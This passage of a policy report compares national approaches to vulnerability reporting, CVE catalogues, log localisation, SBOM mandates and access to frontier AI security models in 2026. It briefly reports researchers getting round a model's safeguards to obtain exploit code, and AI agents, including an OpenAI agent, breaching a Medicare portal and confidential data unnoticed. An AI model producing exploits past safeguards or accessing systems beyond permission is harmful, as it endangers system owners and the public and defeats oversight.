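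National software can fall outside the reporting system. The Act's recitals say that a product which a public administration develops or modifies exclusively for its own use is not on the market, so the reporting duty doesn't apply. A ministry that builds a Linux desktop only for its own staff could discover an attack on it and not have to report it under this law. If a product is on sale in only one member state, the national team need not pass reports about it to anyone else. That is sensible if the code is unique, but nearly all products contain shared libraries, so a neighbouring country may be running software with the same flaw without knowing that attackers have found it.

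A software company's reporting duties depend heavily on where it sells. If attackers exploited a new flaw in Zoho's ManageEngine products, which have European customers, Zoho would have 24 hours to tell a European response team. India's directions would require a report from each organisation attacked.

### One catalogue or several

All these reports, and the warnings that follow them, depend on people agreeing which flaw they are talking about. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the board of the CVE programme that its US government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night. The programme never stopped numbering flaws, but the episode showed defenders in other countries that a single US government contract supported a system they also used.

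Europeans had alternatives ready within weeks. ENISA opened the EU Vulnerability Database in May, as a 2022 directive required. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response team, started GCVE, which lets separate organisations issue vulnerability numbers without asking a central body. GCVE carries over existing CVE numbers, so a flaw that already has one need not get a second, unrelated number.

Ruohonen (2026), in *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, examined 1,510 entries for exploited flaws and 1,291 for flaws that European authorities had coordinated, and every entry had a CVE number. Spain's cybersecurity institute had coordinated more flaws than all the other authorities together, followed by Poland's team. Finland and Slovakia had handled a few, and ENISA accounted for only about 2.1%. None of the coordinated flaws appeared among the exploited ones, which suggests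 that the authorities were not yet assessing exploitation themselves.

These figures predate the new reporting duty, and Ruohonen found that the number of European entries was growing fast. But for now, if CVE closed, the database would keep its existing records and lose most of its supply of new ones. MITRE and vendors such as Microsoft had numbered many of the exploited flaws. ENISA has taken a larger part in the CVE programme, which it joined as a numbering authority in 2024. This larger role reduces American control of the shared system more directly than a separate list does.

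China has run its own catalogues for much longer. CNNVD belongs to a centre under the Ministry of State Security, and CNCERT runs another, CNVD. In 2017 the American company Recorded Future found that CNNVD listed flaws an average of 13 days after their first disclosure, against 33 days for the US government's National Vulnerability Database, so Chinese administrators were better served by their own catalogue. But CNNVD was slow to publish some flaws that Chinese hackers were using, and Recorded Future reported in 2018 that CNNVD's managers had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 entries. Recorded Future has a commercial interest, since it sells intelligence about such hackers, but its comparison of dates is hard to explain innocently and shows why defenders may not want a spy agency to control their only list.

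The American database has also failed, but for a more ordinary reason. In February 2024 its staff were short of money and almost entirely stopped adding severity scores and lists of affected products, leaving thousands of records without them. Defenders who could use a second source were better off, as they were when the CVE record for the Brotli flaw named only Google's project.

Copies of the records and independent analysis of them therefore add resilience. Separate numbers cause confusion when nobody matches them. If a hospital's scanner used Chinese numbers and its supplier's warnings used European ones, somebody would have to work out which referred to the same flaw before anyone could install a fix. Software can do the matching when every catalogue lists the others' numbers, as the EU's does for CVE. A country can therefore run its own database with little harm to others, provided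 it publishes the matching numbers and enters each flaw promptly. If it keeps a flaw out of the shared numbering, foreign defenders will miss it, however good the national catalogue is.

### Keeping security data at home

Discovery also depends on logs, the records that machines keep of logins, connections and running programs. Companies notice intrusions by examining these logs, which data localisation can split up by country.

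China's law is the broadest of the three. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, operators of critical infrastructure must in principle store data in the country, and transfers abroad need a security assessment. India's rules vary by sector. Since 2018, the central bank has required payment companies to keep transaction data only in India, while the 2023 privacy law lets other personal data leave unless the government restricts the destination. The CERT-In directions require organisations to keep 180 days of logs "within the Indian jurisdiction", though the agency later said that organisations could also keep logs abroad if they could produce them in reasonable time.

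The EU has no general rule that data must stay inside its territory, and since 2018 it has barred member states from requiring non-personal data to stay within their borders, except for public security. But it limits the export of personal data, which can include the IP addresses in a log. The proposed rules on sovereign cloud services would add pressure to keep sensitive public-sector data in Europe.

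Splitting logs by country can hide an attack. Suppose a bank operates in ten countries and raises an alarm when one address fails to log in 30 times in an hour. Within an hour, an attacker uses one address to make five failed attempts in each country. No national office sees more than five, but a central team with all the logs sees 50. Pooling logs can also save time. If new malware appears at a branch in Singapore on Monday, a central team can search for it in Frankfurt that afternoon.

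Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo of the Georgia Institute of Technology made the most systematic study of these effects, *The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity*. They examined how a law that barred data from leaving a country would affect the 14 groups of security controls in ISO 27002, an international standard that companies use to organise their defences. They concluded that 13 would suffer. A company could not manage its risks as a whole, would find it harder to buy security services from foreign suppliers, and could share less information about attacks with others. A later paper, with further co-authors, reached similar conclusions about detecting the attack methods catalogued by MITRE.

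This analysis covers what a law would prevent, not what happened under one. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo did not compare break-ins or detection times in countries with and without localisation, and they assumed a strict ban on transfers. Laws that only require a local copy, as India's log rule does in practice, still let a central team work. The later paper had several co-authors who worked for CrowdStrike, whose business depends on collecting data across borders. A better test would compare how fast one multinational detected intrusions in the same country before and after a localisation rule, but companies rarely publish such figures.

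Advocates of localisation can also reply that logs are sensitive. They show which machines an organisation runs and which ones lack a fix, so a foreign store of them is a good target for spies. China's reported order to drop American and Israeli security products rested on this fear. But local storage doesn't remove the danger. In *India CERT-In Cybersecurity Directions 2022*, a critique by the Internet Society and the Indian Internet Freedom Foundation, Biyani, Robachevsky and Waghre (2022) warned that keeping every log for 180 days creates a "honeypot" that attracts thieves. They wanted the duty to cover only security-relevant logs, and only organisations whose failure would hurt the country.

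Biyani and colleagues also objected to the order that Indian organisations set their clocks by government time servers or servers that follow them. Accurate clocks let investigators put events from different machines in order, but good practice is to compare several independent time sources. Making everyone rely on one source creates a monoculture in an often overlooked part of the system. However, the directions allow companies with systems in several countries to use other accurate clocks.

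The Indian government had reasons to intervene. Biyani and colleagues report that companies seldom disclosed their own breaches and that independent researchers revealed most of them. The average Indian breach went unnoticed for 239 days, according to an IBM survey they cite. If CERT-In never hears about an attack, it can't warn other possible victims. Compulsory reporting could therefore improve shared detection if the agency quickly published what others need, such as the address an attack came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

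Such details are small and rarely identify a customer. MISP, an open-source program whose development CIRCL leads, already lets organisations in many countries exchange them. A localisation law could require customer records and full logs to stay in the country but expressly allow these details to leave. For harder cases, such as the bank with five failed logins in each country, every national office could send the centre only a count for each suspicious address. Those counts would reveal the attack in the example, but only because someone already knew which pattern to count. Analysts looking for a method nobody has seen before usually need the full logs, so a strict localisation rule would hinder them most.

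## Do SBOM mandates reduce exposure?

A shared catalogue of flaws helps a ministry only if the ministry knows which components its software contains. When the Brotli flaw became public in October 2026, many administrators could not tell which of their products included the faulty decoder. Governments increasingly want suppliers to provide this information in advance in a software bill of materials (SBOM), or component list. A good list shortens the search for a known flaw, but someone still has to write and install the fix, so the benefit depends on how much of the delay comes from searching.

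### One component, from the list to the decision

CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) use an invented case in which an Indian government office hires a company to build a program called DataAnalyzer. The company assembles it from existing parts, including Apache Tomcat, an open-source web server. The entry for Tomcat might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Component name | Apache Tomcat |
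| Version | 9.0.71 |
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation |
| Identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.tomcat/tomcat@9.0.71 |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Included in | DataAnalyzer |

In March 2025 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a serious flaw in Tomcat, CVE-2025-24813. The public record lists versions of this series up to 9.0.98 as affected. The office's scanner compares the name and version in the SBOM with that record and finds a match. If the office keeps the SBOMs for all its programs in one place, the same search finds every other program that contains an affected version of Tomcat.

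A match doesn't mean that an attacker can use the flaw in this product. The flaw matters only if the server accepts files from visitors, which Tomcat does not do by default, and taking over the machine requires further conditions. The supplier has to check how it set up Tomcat and tell the office the result. It can do so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, which gives the product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. The office can ignore the flaw if the product is not affected. If it is affected, the office should install a newer Tomcat or restrict access to the server until it can.

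All of this depends on an accurate list, and CERT-In's own sample is not accurate. It gives Tomcat's version as 9.0.41 in one row and 9.0.71 in another, and the other three components also have two conflicting versions each. Several of Tomcat's entries are one row too low, so a date appears as its "criticality". The sample is only an example, but the same version conflict in a real list could mislead the office. If a flaw were fixed in version 9.0.50, the office would need to act according to one row but not the other.

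### Two formats and seventeen fields

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats. The Linux Foundation develops SPDX, which is an ISO standard, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains CycloneDX. CycloneDX's developers say more than 300 tools use the format.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 fields that an SBOM should contain, up from seven in the American version of 2021. CISA published it in July with 17 other agencies, including those of India, France and Germany. Eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependencies, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, and the method used to make that fingerprint. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when and with which tool.

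The agencies also want SBOM authors to list indirect dependencies (components inside components) and to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. CISA's aim is for customers to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list, but only a complete list justifies that conclusion. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* identifies the main weakness in its headline. CISA suggests that customers look for unlisted components with tools that analyse the finished program, but its minimum elements don't cover the quality of the list.

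### What the rules require

The EU has the broadest binding rule. From 11 December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for each product in a common machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". They must show it to the authorities on a reasoned request, but need not publish it or give it to customers.

The EU's minimum covers only top-level dependencies, which is a serious limitation. Log4j usually reached products inside other components, so a manufacturer could have met the minimum without listing it. Germany's cybersecurity agency has published stricter technical guidance that covers deeper dependencies, and the Commission can specify the format and contents of SBOMs for the whole EU.

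India combines advice with sector rules. CERT-In's voluntary guidelines recommend that all government, public-sector and essential-service bodies demand SBOMs whenever they buy software, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025). Mandatory provisions in the securities regulator SEBI's August 2024 framework, republished by TaxGuru, require stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms to obtain SBOMs for their critical systems. Their boards must approve an exception when the supplier of an old system can't provide one. KPMG's *SBOM in India's regulatory landscape* (2025) also lists a November 2024 advisory from the central bank on CERT-In's guidelines.

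China issued its standard for the SBOM data format in January 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 47020-2026* (2026) is a recommended standard, so companies may ignore it unless a law, a contract or a purchasing rule refers to it. Its drafters came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Kylin Software, power-grid companies, a state bank and CNCERT, and buyers like these can require their own suppliers to follow it.

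The United States started earliest and has since retreated. A 2021 executive order told federal agencies to expect SBOMs from their software suppliers. A January 2025 order would have required suppliers to provide machine-readable proof of secure development, but the next administration removed that requirement in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office also withdrew its 2022 instruction that agencies collect security declarations from suppliers, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for. Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have had to give the regulator an SBOM. Hospitals receive these lists whether or not they have a process for reading them, according to *CISA updates SBOM guidance with ten new data fields*, a post by the health technology company Paubox.

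| | India | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary in general; binding on firms under the securities regulator | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Recommended standard since 1 August 2026 | Voluntary, except for medical devices |
| Depth | Complete list kept by the supplier; customers may get less | Direct components at least | Internal and external dependencies, including copied open-source code | All components, direct and indirect |
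| Format | SPDX or CycloneDX | Any common machine-readable format | National data format | Any widely used format, mainly SPDX and CycloneDX |
| Who can see it | Customers; a fuller version for authorised parties | Authorities on request; customers if the maker agrees | Companies in the supply chain | Customers who ask and have the leverage |

### The evidence is thin

Nobody seems to have measured how much faster organisations with SBOMs respond to a flaw. In CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), agencies from 15 countries report that organisations with SBOMs found Log4j fairly easily, while others searched by hand. They don't say how long the searches took or how many organisations were involved. The claim is plausible because searching took so much time. An American review board found that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding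 to Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j. But organisations that kept component lists in 2021 were probably better run in other ways too, so a comparison would have to allow for that.

Tests of SBOM tools are more informative and less encouraging. In 2024, researchers led by Sheng Yu compared four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out components, and they produced different lists for the same project. The researchers also showed that an attacker could arrange a project so that the tools missed a malicious component. In another 2024 study, Eric O'Donoghue and colleagues at Montana State University made lists for 2,313 packaged programs, using two tools and two formats, then scanned the lists for known flaws. The number of flaws found in the same software varied with the tool and the format. Two ministries could therefore scan the same product correctly and reach different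 conclusions about what to repair.

Officials who use the lists describe similar problems. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting in July 2025 of 12 people from six US agencies. Participants thought tools were close to producing good lists, though only with extra work. Some suppliers gave them partial lists, or said they used open-source software without naming it. One agency had asked for a supplier's source code and built the SBOM itself. Another had used its size to get what it wanted, which a small agency can't do. The sample is small, but these agencies have more bargaining power than most European ministries, so smaller buyers are unlikely to find it easier to get complete lists.

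Few suppliers publish VEX documents, the participants said, partly because a statement about a flaw can create legal liability. They also doubted the tools that judge whether a product runs the faulty code. Without VEX documents or reliable tools, the customer gets a long list of matches and no indication of which ones matter. But one participant found that SBOMs saved work, because the agency could check only the components that had changed in a new version. AI could reduce the remaining work, since a model that can build an exploit for a component should also be able to check for many of the conditions the exploit needs.

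### What a correct list still misses

Even a perfect SBOM identifies only flaws that someone has found and recorded. Until someone reported Heartbleed, a correct list would have shown a current, apparently healthy version of OpenSSL. Records can also arrive late. The officials at the July 2025 meeting complained that some flaws took months to receive a CVE number.

Hidden malicious code is even harder to detect with an SBOM. In March 2024, an SBOM for a machine running a test version of Debian would have listed the backdoored XZ Utils as the newest official release, with the correct fingerprint, because the attacker had published that release. The SolarWinds attackers put their backdoor into the company's own code for its Orion software, so a list of Orion's outside components would not have changed. After Andres Freund exposed the XZ backdoor, however, an organisation with accurate SBOMs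 could have quickly found its affected machines.

Many tools also miss a decoder that a developer has pasted into a program instead of installing as a package, as happened with several copies of Brotli. The Chinese definition of an SBOM explicitly includes fragments of open-source code, which is more than the EU's minimum requires. Including fragments would have been useful in October, provided that suppliers could detect them.

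Hosted services are another gap because their operators may change the software many times a day. CISA acknowledges that delivering a new SBOM each time could overwhelm supplier and customer. If Zoho gave Indian officials an SBOM in January, it might describe little of the software running in February.

### How foreign is a national product?

An SBOM can embarrass a supplier by showing that a product sold as national relies on components from elsewhere. CERT-In's sample program for an Indian government office has four main components, none of them Indian: Tomcat, the PostgreSQL database, the Postfix mail server and a messaging kit from the American company Twilio. The program could still qualify as mostly Indian under the Make in India order, because the programmers' work would count as local content.

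The list is more useful for showing which foreign components a country could lose. The office could keep running the first three components on its own machines whatever happened abroad. According to the sample, the fourth requires a Twilio account, so Twilio could cut off the office's text messages, much as Microsoft suspended Nayara's email. CERT-In's format has a field for such restrictions, including export controls. The Chinese standard's definitions cover outside network services such as text messaging, email and payments. CISA and its partners chose 17 fields, none of them specifically for dependencies on outside services, although these matter most to a government worried about sanctions.

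SBOMs can show how much "sovereign" software depends on shared code, which gives opponents of substitution evidence and helps supporters decide which few components to replace or learn to maintain. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can request SBOMs for whole categories of products to assess how far the EU depends on particular components, especially open-source ones. The results could show the Commission which projects most need paid maintainers.

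But an SBOM does not record nationality well. CERT-In's "origin" field records whether a component is open-source or commercial, not which country it comes from. An American foundation may host a project whose maintainers live in Germany and India. A supplier can also hide a component's history by renaming it. If an SBOM listed Huawei's openGauss only under its own name, it would not show that openGauss descends from PostgreSQL, and a scanner looking for PostgreSQL flaws would miss it. CERT-In warns that customers may miss security updates after such a rebranding. CycloneDX can record a component's ancestors, but the 17 minimum fields do not require this. If a government favours software that looks national when it awards contracts, suppliers have a reason to leave out the ancestry, and that omission makes the government's own offices harder to protect.

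### A map for attackers?

Suppliers often object that an SBOM shows attackers where to look for flaws. AI makes this objection more serious, because an attacker who obtained a ministry's SBOMs could have a model compare them with every published flaw and begin building exploits within minutes. To limit this risk, CERT-In advises suppliers to keep a public version without sensitive details and a private one for authorised parties.

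The usual reply is that attackers can work out much of the list themselves. Anyone can read the component files of an open-source product. Closed programs that customers install are harder to inspect, but tools can recognise common libraries inside them, and Claude Mythos Preview worked on Windows fixes without the source code. Defenders gain more from the list because they have to find every vulnerable component, while an attacker needs only one.

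That reply is persuasive for software that people can download. It is much weaker for a hosted service, where outsiders can't examine the program and would learn something new from a leaked list. Large collections are also riskier than single files, because a government that held both the SBOMs of many products and reports of unfixed flaws could match the two, and so could anyone who stole them. Governments can limit the danger by leaving most lists with suppliers and customers and collecting only what they need for a particular investigation.

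Secrecy also delays customers, who must wait for the supplier's reply before they can rule out a flaw in a component removed from the list. Since AI agents can build some exploits in less than a day, a reply that takes three days may come too late.

### Whether common formats create cooperation

SBOMs can give countries a common way to identify software components, as CVE numbers do for flaws. A German supplier can send the same SBOM to customers in Paris and Delhi, and each can check it against the same public records without asking the supplier. India's CERT-In signed both CISA's 2025 statement and the 2026 minimum, and its own guidelines recommend the same two formats. Governments can therefore favour domestic suppliers and still share this part of their defences. The signatories of the 2025 statement left policy to each country but warned that different technical versions could hinder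 adoption. No Chinese agency signed either document.

Some differences between the signatories' SBOM guidance are already awkward. Germany's guidance keeps information about flaws out of the SBOM, because the components of a released version stay the same while the list of known flaws keeps growing. CERT-In's includes fields for flaws and patch status, so an Indian SBOM can be out of date within a day even if the software has not changed. CERT-In also recommends identifiers built from the supplier's name, whereas public databases usually list Tomcat, for example, under the name Java programmers use to install it, so a scanner that compares identifiers exactly would miss the match. Indian suppliers could avoid this by including both identifiers, since the 2026 minimum includes every identifier a component has.

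The Chinese standard creates a larger divide because it sets its own elements and file requirements. SPDX can describe fragments of copied code and CycloneDX can describe outside services, so software could probably convert most of a Chinese list to these formats. Chinese buyers could also accept SPDX and CycloneDX files from foreign suppliers, as CISA advises organisations to do with any widely used format. If they insist on the Chinese format, foreign open-source projects have little reason to produce it, and Chinese companies will have to make the lists themselves.

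## Can a country count on access to the best AI for its defence?

A component list helps an office find flaws that someone has already recorded. The office needs an AI model that can search code to find unrecorded flaws quickly, and in 2026 the strongest of these models came from a few American companies. A government can therefore run its own software on its own machines and still depend on the US government for access to the tool that checks it. In June, the US Commerce Department used a single letter to cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models.

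### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from using both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

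The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

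Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos 5 early. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials objected to a South Korean telecoms company they thought had ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarising a Wired article, identifies the company as SK Telecom and reports that Anthropic cut off its access at the White House's request. SK Telecom denies the ties. Its parent group does business in China and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009. If these accounts are right, American officials' distrust was enough to take a defensive tool from a company in an allied country.

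The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American according to Anthropic, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also made four commitments:

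- to give the US government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- to tell it quickly about serious ways round those safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common security standard for the industry

### A legal question nobody settled

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

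Both uses were new, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for concern.

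Private letters of this kind are common for chip shipments to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but none had gone this far. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Nayara likewise dropped its petition against Microsoft in Delhi when service was restored, before a judge could rule. Because Legion's case also ended without a ruling, the Commerce Department could send another such letter.

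The practical damage in June was probably small. The models had been out for three days, and the cut-off lasted less than three weeks. Techzine reports that some Glasswing members, including the industrial security firm Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview.

Another cut-off could be harder on foreign users. In June Anthropic had to disable the models for Americans too, which gave Washington and the company a reason to settle quickly. Anthropic now verifies the identity of applicants for its strongest security tools, so it could shut out only the foreign ones if it received a similar order about Mythos, and fewer Americans would complain.

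### Who has access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, most of them American. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, the only body outside the US known to have access to Mythos until June was Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. It chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times' source listed Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

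A country's presence on this list means only that some organisation there had an invitation. ENISA was admitted in June after weeks of negotiation, but Techzine reports that it learned after the American order that it could not have access. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic had promised it. By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

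| Country or body | Admission to Glasswing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the first members, in April | Approved organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| Britain | AI Security Institute, by April | Only known foreign body with access until June |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, in June | Anthropic reportedly removed SK Telecom at the White House's request |
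| EU | ENISA invited by June | Lost its place within days; testing Mythos 5 by September |
| India | A few unnamed organisations, in June | CERT-In gained access by early November |
| China | None known | Domestic tools and open-weight models |

On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as checking flaws and responding to attacks. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for it, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that simulate attacks, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers the riskiest testing, on systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to this top level.

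Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so Washington now has a regular say in who gets the fullest version of the tool, in addition to the emergency power it used in June. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, which includes the same models. A foreign hospital or electricity company can therefore get most of the benefit without that review.

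Buying from a second American company helps if the first changes its prices or policies, but does little if the US government restricts access. In late June, OpenAI limited a preview of its new model to partners whom the administration approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French site BDM, reports that ENISA is testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, so US restrictions of this kind could apply to both models.

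### India's substitutes

India spent five months trying to get Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few Indian organisations joined Glasswing in June, but that CERT-In did not yet have the model. On 13 July S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said the government was negotiating with both Washington and the companies, and that American export restrictions were a hurdle.

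CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "war room" where officials used other AI models to test code and fix flaws. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports an estimate that these models had 60% to 70% of Mythos's ability. Krishnan called the work a "dry run" to get procedures ready for when Mythos arrived.

The ministry does not seem to have published the basis for the 60% to 70% figure, which depends heavily on the task. In the tests on Windows fixes, the public model Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system using 83% as many flaws as Mythos Preview did, but completed no exploits. The gap may be much wider for unknown flaws. An earlier Claude Opus model found 22 flaws in Firefox and Mythos Preview helped to find 271, though the two searches may have differed in length and cost. India's substitutes were probably adequate for judging whether a published fix mattered,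 but much weaker at finding unreported flaws.

They may not have been independent of the United States either. In May, Outlook Business reported that Indian organisations were using Claude Opus 4.7 because they could not get Mythos. The June order did not cover Opus 4.7, but a broader one would have cut off access to it as well.

CERT-In finally gained access in early November. Ministry sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* said the agency would send work to the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". It is starting with limited data in an isolated environment. This caution is sensible, since using a foreign company's model to examine a national system also shows that company how the system works.

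### Chinese tools and models anyone can download

China never had access to Mythos. Its security company 360 says it has made significant progress with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, according to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the London defence think tank RUSI. No published test seems to compare 360's system with Mythos. China's 2021 rules limit which foreigners the company may tell about any flaw it finds.

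Other countries can download open-weight models, the best known of which are Chinese, and run them on their own machines. Nobody abroad can switch off these copies, and the code they examine stays on those machines.

The evidence on how well open-weight models find flaws is mixed. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples, but those flaws were simple. An older Kimi model found none of the harder flaws in David and Gervais's test. The small, cheap models in the HoF-Bench test did better on web software than on programs in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel. An open-weight model would therefore probably catch many ordinary mistakes in a ministry's web software, but it would be a poor replacement for Mythos in checking an operating system.

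The gap may close. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. But attackers would get them too. A defender's security depends on how its model compares with its attackers' models, so an open-weight fallback gives reasonable protection against a gang using the same model and much less against a state with a better one.

American policy could also weaken this fallback. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a press release for a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, notes that Washington has reportedly considered restricting domestic use of Chinese open models. In November the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski argue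 that if allies had to follow, the same government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback.

Such a ban could not delete model files that a ministry in Paris or Delhi already holds. It could still affect the ministry's suppliers, since a company with American government contracts might refuse to use a Chinese model anywhere. It would also be hard to rule out that the model's makers had trained it to overlook certain flaws. Running the model locally does not solve that problem, though comparing its findings with another model's would help.

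### Who hears first

Access to a model is of limited use if another government has known for weeks which flaws it can find. An American executive order of 2 June asks developers to offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Anthropic has also promised to give the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and to take part in a new official clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. If unfixed flaws go into that clearinghouse, American agencies could learn about a flaw in LibreOffice before the German state that depends on it. China compels makers to report flaws, whereas these American arrangements rest largely on companies' promises, though Anthropic made its promises while trying to get an export ban lifted.

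On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and the order in which governments heard mattered to nearly every country. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the finding was valid and concerned algorithms in use. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

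Keeping the details of the weakness secret is defensible, because nobody can replace the world's encryption in a week. But an official in Delhi or Warsaw who hasn't been briefed can't tell which systems to change first. National ciphers don't necessarily help. China's SM2 uses the same general kind of mathematics as several Western standards, so outsiders can't tell whether the weakness affects it.

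Governments may also depend on foreign AI companies to learn of breaches of their own systems. Australia was among the countries that gained access to Mythos in June, and the technology magazine Information Age reported that Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the decision. The magazine later reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal that same month, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

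CERT-In described the same dependence in a critical alert in October about AI agents that had accessed confidential data. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations noticed, and that every case came to light only when the AI provider disclosed it. India's six-hour reporting rule does not help here, because the six hours begin only when an organisation notices the attack. A government could instead require AI companies to report such incidents within a fixed number of days as a condition of doing business in its territory.

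### Three ways to keep access

Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain cannot compete with the United States and China in building frontier models. They recommend that Britain run capable models locally, record the loss of AI access as a national risk, and negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also want steady investment in skills and continued spending on basic security.

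Local deployment would protect a country from a sudden cut-off, because the model would keep working. This is easy with open-weight models. With a closed American model, the company would have to hand over the model's weights, the files that make it up, and there is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI would do this for Mythos-class models. Washington could also object on firmer legal ground than in June, since earlier American export rules had explicitly covered weights. A local copy would go out of date. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June, and by December it was also offering 5.1 and 5.2. A government would need permission for each new copy, so the United States could still limit it to older models.

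A guarantee between governments would address what happened in June more directly if it included a notice period. Even 30 days' warning would have let foreign defenders finish urgent searches and move to another model. But the guarantee would only be as reliable as the government that made it, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows how little Washington wanted to commit itself. Britain, Australia and South Korea were close US allies, but their citizens lost access along with everyone else.

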